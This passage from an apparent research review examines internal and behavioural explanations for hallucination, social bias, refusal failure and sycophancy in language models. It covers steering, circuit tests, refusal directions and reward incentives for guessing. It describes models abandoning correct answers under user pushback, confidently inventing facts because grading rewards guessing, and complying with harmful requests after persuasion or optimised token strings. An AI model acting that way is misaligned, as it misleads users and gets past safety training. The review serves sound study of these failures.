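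The steering worked. The reference for its effect was copying the final token's activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer and every later one. Steering had 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the steering vectors were much longer than the typical difference between a model's activations on the two prompts, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. Vectors of that typical length had almost no effect. Copying the correct prompt's activation at only the steered layer had less than 2% of the reference effect, so the steering did not work simply by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces there.

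Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering was strong, so their result doesn't show how often this happens. Neither of their tasks is one of the four failures, but several experiments on those failures also used very large vectors. Ferrando and colleagues' vectors for unknown names were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, and Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied a racial difference vector by 40.

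A model can also use an edited internal value in its normal computation. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal value for part of the current state but left the written text alone. If the model was computing from that value, it would apply the next move to the edited state, and it did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards one fixed answer. Refusal and sycophancy have no comparable rule that determines what should come next, so researchers have to test them less directly.

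### Measuring what a circuit carries

The connections between the components of a circuit are called edges. Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change what one component receives from another without changing anything else.

The usual tests compare a clean run, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted run, which lacks it. In a circuit-only run, the circuit's edges keep their clean values and all other edges get their corrupted values. A run with the circuit removed does the reverse. Two measures follow:

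faithfulness = (circuit only − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

loss on removal = (clean − circuit removed) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a refusal score is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted one, a gap of 10 points. If the circuit alone gives 4, it recovers 9 of those points, so its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing it gives −3, the score falls by 8 points, so the loss is 0.8. Removing a faithful circuit can cause little loss if other components can produce the same effect. A circuit that works only together with components outside it can have a high loss but low faithfulness.

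Mediation through a direction needs one more run. The experimenter removes the circuit but restores the activation's value along the direction, which is called its coordinate:

share restored = (coordinate restored − circuit removed) / (clean − circuit removed).

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared steered runs with unsteered ones in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits with 8% to 11% of the edges recovered 85% of the effect of steering refusal. In the two smaller models, steering vectors computed in three ways had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits were largely interchangeable. Because the comparison was between steered and unsteered runs, these circuits show how a steering vector takes effect once it is added, but not where refusal comes from in an unsteered model.

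### Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Like Arditi and colleagues, they computed it as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They searched for one circuit that produces the activation's coordinate along this direction at a middle layer, and another that carries the coordinate's effect from there to the reply.

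They measured refusal in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model is about to refuse. On 64 harmful prompts the average was 4.943, equivalent to odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing. Removing the 3,000 edges that ranked highest for producing the coordinate lowered it to −9.734, which is strongly in favour of complying. Restoring only the coordinate brought it back to 4.099:

share restored = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 13.833 / 14.677 = 94.2%.

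Restoring the whole activation at that layer brought the score back to 4.943. Removing random sets of edges barely changed the score, which stayed between 4.55 and 4.70. The written replies followed the same pattern. The model normally refused 93.8% of the prompts. It refused 20.3% with the selected edges removed and 95.3% when only those edges kept their clean values.

The 94.2% is less surprising than it looks, because the experiment concentrated the damage on the coordinate from the start. The corrupted values came from a run in which the experimenters had erased the refusal direction at every layer, and they picked the edges for their effect on the coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accept this limit and don't claim that all natural refusal runs along one dimension.

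A comparison between ordinary prompts might give a lower figure. Reblitz-Richardson copied a single harm direction between matched requests and reproduced only 33% to 59% of the effect on refusal, though in other models and with a different direction.

Joining the two circuits gives better evidence that the direction is a natural dividing point. Together they had 10,699 edges and a faithfulness of 85.61%, while a set of the same size chosen without reference to the direction reached 71.10%. Qwen refused 90.63% of prompts when only the joined circuits kept their clean values, compared with 51.56% for the other set. However, the joined circuits passed on the whole activation at the middle layer, so these results may not be due to the coordinate alone. The corrupted run again had the direction erased.

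### Sycophancy on instruction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a sycophancy direction from the work on persona vectors, computed from activations during the reply. Steering Qwen against this direction lowered its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. When steering could act only through a circuit of 2,998 edges, the score was 39.4, so the circuit accounted for nearly all of the effect.

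They then tested how much of a natural change in sycophancy depends on the direction. They instructed Qwen either to be sycophantic or not to be, without any pressure from a user, and measured how strongly it preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. The preference was 0.2508 with the first instruction and −0.1460 with the second, a shift of 0.3968.

To divide up this shift, they ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its activations at one layer with values from the other run. Replacing only the coordinate removed 29.73% of the shift, replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.80%. The first two figures come from separate interventions and needn't add up to the third, because later layers can combine the parts nonlinearly. The rest of the shift may survive because the replacement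 covered only the reply, so the instruction itself could still affect later layers.

Nearly 30% is a lot for one direction among thousands of dimensions, so the direction has a causal role, but most of what the instruction changed lies in other directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences between examples point the same way as their average. This may explain the result, because if different sycophantic answers change the activations in different ways, one average direction will fit them poorly.

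The table compares the results for the two behaviours.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in a circuit that carries steering | 8,000 (4.1%) | 2,998 (4.3%) |
| Edges in a connected circuit that produces the coordinate | 699 (0.3%) | Over 14,656 (3.1%) |
| Share of the tested effect that depends on the coordinate | 94.2% | 29.73% |

The second row shows that only refusal has a compact mechanism for producing the coordinate. For sycophancy, even the largest circuit tested had a faithfulness of 77.1%, below the usual threshold of 85%. The first row alone would suggest that both behaviours have compact mechanisms.

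The last row needs more caution. Part of the gap between 94.2% and 29.73% could arise because the refusal test repaired damage to the coordinate, while the sycophancy test compared two instructions. A fairer comparison would copy the refusal coordinate from a harmless request into a closely matched harmful one.

Another result supports the view that sycophancy mostly bypasses the direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ranked edges by how much they contributed to the difference between the two instructions. Removing the top 50 edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.19 to 45.87, but they reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the coordinate.

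These results all come from a model that was told to flatter or agree. A model that gives in to a user without being told to may depend on other parts, such as the early attention heads that Chen and colleagues found carrying a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored the sycophancy, and its scores were not checked against human ratings.

### A search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied sycophancy under real pushback. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in one of four ways and let the model answer again. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama did so 43.1% of the time. Asking "Are you sure?" caused this most often in Qwen, while telling the model that its answer was upsetting caused it most often in Llama.

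They then looked for a direction that distinguishes the activations before a model gives in from those before it holds firm. They recorded these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the second answer began. They also took steps to avoid a misleading probe score, which matter here because earlier sections described high scores for sycophancy.

1. **Judge the final answer.** A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer while abandoning it. A simple search for the correct answer would have missed 18 to 24 percentage points of the capitulations, so they used another model to judge which answer the reply settled on.

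2. **Compare replies to the same question.** Some questions are easier to give up on than others, and a direction could pick up their topics. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, they took the difference between the two average activations, then averaged these differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

3. **Test on new questions.** Four conversations about one question share most of their text. If three of them help to compute the direction, the fourth is hardly a new example. They therefore held out every conversation about a question together.

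4. **Repeat the search with meaningless labels.** They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and ran the whole procedure again. To pass, the real direction had to beat the average shuffled score by two standard deviations.

5. **Look for something known to be there.** The same procedure had to find a direction for whether the prompt contained any pushback at all.

6. **Set the standard in advance.** They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 before they would try to change behaviour with the direction.

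The first attempt, which used 52 conversations from 13 questions, shows why this was necessary. The direction scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on new questions, about the same as guessing. Each activation has 1,536 numbers, so a direction can separate 52 examples even when the labels are meaningless.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on new questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
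| Score needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Score for the presence of pushback | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction barely beat the shuffled labels, Llama's didn't beat them, and both scored far below 0.70. The perfect scores in the last row show that the procedure works, but pushback is very easy to detect because prompts with and without it contain different text. A known but weak signal would have better tested whether the procedure could find a subtle one.

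The result conflicts with that of Gupta and colleagues, whose predictions of which answers would change had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both studies used the last token before the answer. Matching by question doesn't explain the difference, because Aamir and Bin Adil got similar scores without it (0.563 and 0.583). Model size may explain it, or question format may, since Gupta and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions.

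Because the direction failed the test, Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering with it. A direction that predicts nothing might still steer a model, since a large enough vector can change behaviour without matching anything in the model's ordinary activations. The null result is therefore evidence against a single direction explaining capitulation at that position in these two models. Other positions, attention heads or combinations of several directions could still explain it.

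### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole activation is safer than adding a large vector because it uses activations that the model really produces. But in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that copying only one direction can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

A simple example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The first value changes with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

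Now suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run with input 5, along a direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although neither of the first two values normally contributes to the output. The first value differs between the runs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second.

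Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. They trained two directions, one in a feedforward network and one in the residual stream, to make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, preferred the wrong name.

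| What they copied | Feedforward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer. An effective direction could be found even after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. The residual stream direction passed the same checks.

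The problem also arises with factual answers, so it is relevant to hallucination. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, at layers where copying the whole feedforward activation had a negligible effect. A direction that changes a factual answer needn't be where the model stores or retrieves the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that good directions also fail the check for a disconnected part. In the toy network, the third value plainly carries the input, yet removing the disconnected part of its direction lowered the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

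They also consider the GPT-2 Small evidence weak. The feedforward direction changed the model's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They object that each direction in the factual experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one answer.

The toy example is a good objection to relying on the disconnected-part check alone, but it doesn't explain the comparison with the whole activation. The direction shifts the preference by 46.7% while the complete activation shifts it the other way, so the direction's effect is poor evidence that the feedforward network normally carries this information.

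### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. If an activation is split into parts at right angles to one another, then for small changes the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts shift the output in the opposite direction.

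Suppose changing the prompt moves an activation by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of movement in either dimension. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. The direction (0.924, 0.383) lies halfway between the change in the activation and the direction that raises the output fastest. Copying only the activation's component along this direction moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.21. The extra effect comes from moving 0.354 in the second dimension, where the prompt caused no movement.

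Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours this kind of mixture. On the CausalGym benchmark, directions trained this way typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of exceeding it. This removed most of the excess across 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters, when the effect was measured at the last state before the output.

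A large steering effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction produces the behaviour if the direction was optimised for that effect, as Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal directions were. This is less of a problem for a difference in means, because its calculation doesn't reward a large effect, although choosing the most effective of many candidates reintroduces some of it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's results pass this check for both behaviours, since restoring or replacing the whole activation always had a larger effect than doing the same to the coordinate alone.

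### Random directions and random circuits

Almost any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so an experimenter also has to show that the chosen direction has more effect than others of the same length. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded mainly to the direction for its task, but Qwen responded to several other structured directions of equal length. If they had tested only the intended direction, Qwen's response would have looked specific to it.

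A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. A harder test for a sycophancy direction would be to compare it with a direction computed for another behaviour, such as formality, and scaled to the same length.

Circuits need controls for the same reason. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed 50 random edges instead of the 50 they had selected for sycophancy, the score still fell from 80.19 to 72.02, about a quarter of the drop caused by removing the selected edges. Without this control, they might have attributed the entire drop from the selected edges to the circuit.

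A random circuit also has to be a fair comparison. Edges scattered through the model may not form a path from the steered layer to the output, and without one they can't carry an effect, however important they are. Cheng and colleagues used random circuits with twice as many edges as the real ones, which still recovered less than 10% of the steering effect. For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a connected random circuit, which recovered 0.15%.

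### From small open models to deployed ones

The most complete test of mediation covers two behaviours in one model with 7 billion parameters, and the capitulation study used models with 1 to 1.5 billion. Larger models may work differently, and a circuit that is necessary in a small model could be one of several routes to the same behaviour in a large one. Pandey's shared attention heads, for example, had no clear effect on sycophancy in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because of backup pathways.

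These tests require access to activations, so only the developer can run them on a closed model. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing its known-answer features.

That is causal evidence about hallucination in a commercial product. But it comes from individual prompts and mostly from very strong interventions, so it doesn't show what share of Claude's hallucinations depends on these features. To estimate that share, a developer could collect many questions about familiar names that Claude answers wrongly, set the features to the values they take when Claude declines a similar question, and count how many false answers disappear.

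## Behavioural explanations and the evidence that would decide

Behavioural explanations attribute the four failures to a model's training text and the replies that developers reward. They are easier to test than internal explanations and apply to both closed and open models.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because training and testing reward it, and extended the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns 0, so guessing is the better choice even when p is 1%.

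A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, then

average score for guessing = p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. A guess that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points without a penalty and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 with a penalty of 1.

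Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. They also measured what a developer would lose by reducing hallucination. Four models each answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The table shows the results. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

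| Model | Right answers before | Right answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's rate of wrong answers by about 30 points and its accuracy by 7 points. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the drop in accuracy. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised every model's score.

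Stating the penalty also made the models decline more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. If they guessed only because tests usually reward it, a stated penalty should have stopped them from guessing when they were likely to lose points. Either the habit of guessing persists when the reward is gone, or the models can't tell which of their answers are wrong. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found make the second explanation plausible in some cases.

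This experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a repair, but it doesn't show that they caused the hallucinations, because it didn't involve training a model under different grading. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Training may provide a more direct incentive. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which replies people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models learn people's preference for confident answers over hedged ones, so a plausible invented answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

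### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also explain where a model's false answers come from. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Even if the training text contained no errors, the model would have to guess any birthday it had never seen.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly,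 the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear.

The bound applies before chat training, which can teach a model to decline to answer. But the link between rarity and hallucination seems to persist in practice. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models invented more about concepts that were rarer in their training text, and reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

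Rarity doesn't easily explain why models have often invented references, because a published paper usually appears in many places and so should rarely be a one-off fact. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation already concerns the inside of the model, and it might cover the paper that Claude wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy. Rarity also can't easily explain HK+ errors, where the model gets a question wrong but reliably answers it correctly under another prompt.

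### Explanations for the other three failures

The usual behavioural explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches a model to agree. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which cites work by Sharma and others on sycophancy, starts from the premise that preference data often favour agreement and confident writing over correctness. This would explain why sycophancy appears in models from many developers. It also implies that sycophancy should be worst where raters can't check the facts.

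However, preference data can't be the whole cause, since Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models give in to pressure too. Preference data may strengthen a tendency that models already learned from predicting human conversation.

The behavioural explanation for social bias is that models reproduce regularities in their training text. If the text mentions female nurses more often than male ones, a model that predicts it well will assign a higher probability to a nurse being a woman. This fits the finding that Gemma 2 2B generated mostly Black patients when asked for a history of cocaine abuse. It fits the hiring results less well, because those gaps favoured Black candidates and women. A second influence, such as later training that overcorrects, could account for them. But an explanation with two opposing influences can fit any gap after the fact, so researchers need to specify in advance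 which influence will be stronger.

Refusal failure may come from gaps in safety training. Developers can train a model on only a limited set of harmful requests, and the model may refuse only requests that resemble them. If so, harmful requests should succeed more often when they use unusual wording, less common languages or elaborate justifications. This is a good explanation of why attacks work at all, and developers can act on it by adding the missing examples. Outsiders can rarely test it directly because they can't see the training examples.

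### One false belief behind two failures

Xu and colleagues derive sycophancy and hallucination from one kind of mistake. They model an agent that must either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Raters approve of agreement with probability a and of honesty with probability h. The agent doesn't know these values and can only form beliefs in which they add up to 1. If it believes that agreement wins approval 60% of the time, it must also believe that honesty wins approval 40% of the time.

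The agent learns from the ratings of its own replies. If s is the share of replies in which it agrees, the belief that best fits these ratings is

believed approval for agreeing = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − h),

and the agent agrees when this is above 0.5.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 80% of honest ones. An agent that has always been honest concludes that agreeing would win approval 20% of the time, so it stays honest. An agent that has always agreed sees 60% approval and concludes that honesty would get 40%, so it keeps agreeing and never discovers that honesty would get 80%. The tipping point is s = 0.75, where the agent has agreed in three quarters of its replies and believes that agreeing wins approval with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

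If raters approve of each kind of reply less than half the time, the agent keeps switching between them. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when h, the approval rate for honest replies, is above 0.5 and a, the rate for agreeing replies, is below 0.5. An agent that could learn the two values separately would only need h to be greater than a to settle on honesty. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a true but less polished answer in place of honesty.

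The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has only two possible replies, chooses whichever it believes raters prefer, and can't represent a world in which raters like both. Xu and colleagues assume this limited belief and don't look for it in any model's activations. It is also unclear whether preference training would produce such a belief, since it can make well-rated replies more likely without giving the model any belief about raters.

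Xu and colleagues tested six models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each model replied to users' factual errors for 50 rounds at each of 100 combinations of a and h. The prompt included the model's ten most recent replies and the reward for each. As predicted, the models were mostly honest when only honesty was likely to earn a reward, and they switched between the two kinds of reply most often when neither was likely to earn one.

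A model could produce a similar pattern by following a much simpler rule, repeating a reply after a reward and switching after a failure, with no belief about how the two rewards are related. It would switch constantly when rewards are rare, and would mostly be honest when honesty usually earns a reward and agreement rarely does. The experiment also shows how models respond to rewards listed in a prompt, which may differ from how training changes them.

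Even if the theory is right, the two failures need not share an internal cause. A model could confuse agreement with honesty in one set of components and fluency with accuracy in another. One test would be to train probes to estimate how much approval a model predicts for each kind of reply. The theory implies that when one prediction rises the other must fall, even on prompts where raters like both replies.

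### Where the explanations make different predictions

A mechanism inside a model explains how a particular answer arises, and training can explain why that mechanism exists. For example, a merely familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer, and this may be because training rewarded guessing. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not evidence against the other.

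Internal explanations are also limited in what they can add. A model's weights and the text it has processed so far determine its activations. With enough records of how one model responds, someone could in principle predict its failures without inspecting its internals. The practical value of an internal explanation depends on whether activations make failures easier to predict or repair than the records do.

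Behavioural and internal explanations can lead to different predictions about failures that look the same from outside. Gaps in safety training could explain why persuasive justifications and strings of optimised tokens both make Llama-2 7B comply with harmful requests. In Zhao and colleagues' results, however, persuasion usually stopped the model from representing the request as harmful, while optimised strings rarely did. If this is right, strengthening the refusal direction only when the model represents a request as harmful should work much more often against optimised strings than against persuasion, a difference that a behavioural explanation gives no reason to expect.

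Such comparisons need closely matched prompts. The three proposed modes of sycophancy, for example, produce similar text but came from differently worded prompts. Reading activations from finished answers, as Baez and colleagues did for sycophancy, creates a similar problem because the answers differ.

An internal explanation should also let researchers predict an intervention's side effects before they run it. Someone who thinks that a few attention heads carry information about a user's opinion can predict that ablating them will reduce sycophancy, leave factual accuracy unchanged and perhaps make the model ignore correct opinions too. They can use mediation results to predict how much sycophancy should fall. Explaining side effects after seeing them is much easier than predicting them, and most of the studies in earlier sections did not publish predictions first.

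### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Internal explanations could also prove their worth on inputs unlike those used to develop them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model had to:

- find the name that appears only once in a sentence
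- decide whether a price falls within a given range
- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- follow an instruction not to reveal that a passage comes from Harry Potter

For each task, they first used patching to find the part of the activations that carries a key intermediate result, which in the city task is the country. Copying that part from a run about Paris into a run about Tokyo should change the answer from Japan to France.

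They then used the same part to judge new answers, a method they call counterfactual simulation. If the model says that an unfamiliar city is in Peru, for example, the experimenter copies the country part from that run into several runs about other cities that the model answers correctly. If the model now answers "Peru" in those runs too, it probably reached its original answer in its usual way, so that answer is likely to be right. If it doesn't, something else in the original prompt may have produced "Peru", and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

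Huang and colleagues made inputs unfamiliar by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Replacing common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets reduced accuracy on the name task from 98% to 83%. The table covers seven of their ten tests and gives AUROC scores for predicting which answers were right. For output probabilities, it shows the best of four versions in each test, which favours that method.

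| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
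| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was large for names and prices, where the mechanism is well understood, and small for MMLU, whose questions share little except their format. The lead in the last row is within the margin of error. On ordinary MMLU questions, output probabilities scored slightly higher, at 0.810 against 0.785.

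A probe's score on familiar examples can be misleading. On the name task, the ordinary probe scored 0.822 with familiar prompts, but 0.607 with Chinese names and 0.444, worse than guessing, with a reworded question.

This is the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps to predict behaviour. But Huang and colleagues left out two important comparisons, with a predictor that reads only the prompt and with asking the same question several times in different words. Counterfactual simulation checks whether an answer stays the same when the background changes inside the model, and rewording the question would check something similar from outside. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA is a simple version of that outside check.

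They also found that some parts of the early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. This matters for research on the four failures because a refusal direction, for example, could be essential for refusing even if refusal failures begin elsewhere. Of the five tasks, the Harry Potter task is the closest to refusal, and none tests social bias or sycophancy.

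### A four-by-four experiment

A single experiment could test most of these differences by applying four interventions, one aimed at each failure, and measuring all four failures after each one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a reasonable model to start with, because earlier studies have found an unknown-name direction, a refusal direction and early opinion heads in it. The bias intervention would be the weakest of the four, since Tripathy and Buckmann's steering with race and gender directions did not reliably change this model's decisions.

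| Failure | Intervention | Test prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Strengthen the unknown-name direction | Questions the model can't answer | Questions it answers reliably |
| Social bias | Move race and gender to the midpoint between groups | CVs that differ only in the name | CVs that differ in a relevant qualification |
| Refusal failure | Strengthen the refusal direction | Harmful requests the model often accepts | Harmless requests with alarming wording |
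| Sycophancy | Ablate the early opinion heads | Questions with a wrong opinion from the user | Questions with a correct opinion from the user |

The experimenters would first adjust each intervention on separate prompts until it halved the failure it targeted, then fix its strength. Otherwise one intervention could seem to have broader effects than another simply because it was stronger. An intervention would count as a failed repair if it couldn't halve its target failure without lowering performance on any control by more than 2 percentage points. The experimenters would also count refusals separately from right answers.

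They would compare each intervention with random ones of the same kind and size:

specific effect = reduction from the intervention − average reduction from random ones.

If ablating the opinion heads lowered sycophancy from 40% to 20%, and ablating random heads lowered it to 37%, the effect specific to the opinion heads would be 20 − 3 = 17 points. With 1,000 prompts per failure and a failure rate of 40%, a measured change would be accurate to within about 4 points. Measuring social bias would require several thousand pairs of CVs, because the largest hiring gap that Karvonen and Marks found was only 12 points.

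The text-only comparison would have two parts. The first would replace each intervention with an instruction, such as "answer only if you are sure" or "ignore the user's opinion", and run the same 16 tests. The second would train a separate language model to predict failures from the prompts and the tested model's past results, without access to the tested model's activations. Its predictions would be compared with those from probes and counterfactual simulation on new subjects, languages and formats, and with predictions based on output probabilities and repeated answers.

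Everyone involved would publish predictions before seeing the results. Supporters of separate causes might predict that each intervention halves the failure it targets and leaves the others unchanged, while supporters of one shared cause might predict that each intervention halves all four. Suppose the intervention for hallucination reduced hallucination by 45%, social bias by 5%, refusal failure by 10% and sycophancy by 20%. The first prediction would be off by an average of 10 percentage points (5, 5, 10 and 20) and the second by 30 (5, 45, 40 and 30), so the results for this intervention would favour separate causes.

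| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Each intervention reduces only its own failure, and the controls hold | Separate internal causes |
| Every intervention reduces all four failures, and the controls hold | A shared internal cause |
| Two failures always change together, but the others don't | A cause shared by those two |
| Failures fall, but performance on the controls falls too | General damage or general caution |
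| Instructions have the same effects, and the text-only predictor does as well as the internal ones | A behavioural explanation is enough in practice |

Showing that all four failures have separate causes would require a double dissociation for each of the six pairs, so each of the four interventions would have to have little effect on the other three failures. A partial result is more likely. For instance, strengthening the refusal direction may also reduce hallucination, because declining is the right response both to harmful requests and to questions the model can't answer. The controls would help to show whether the model had become better at choosing when to decline or was just declining more. Silencing H-Neurons would be a useful fifth intervention because it would directly test for a shared cause.

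None of these tests would show whether rewards created the mechanisms. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, penalising wrong answers in only one, and run the experiment on both. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that the penalised copy should hallucinate less. If it did, and removing its unknown-name direction brought the false answers back, the penalty would explain why the model had learned to decline, and the model would be using that direction to do it.
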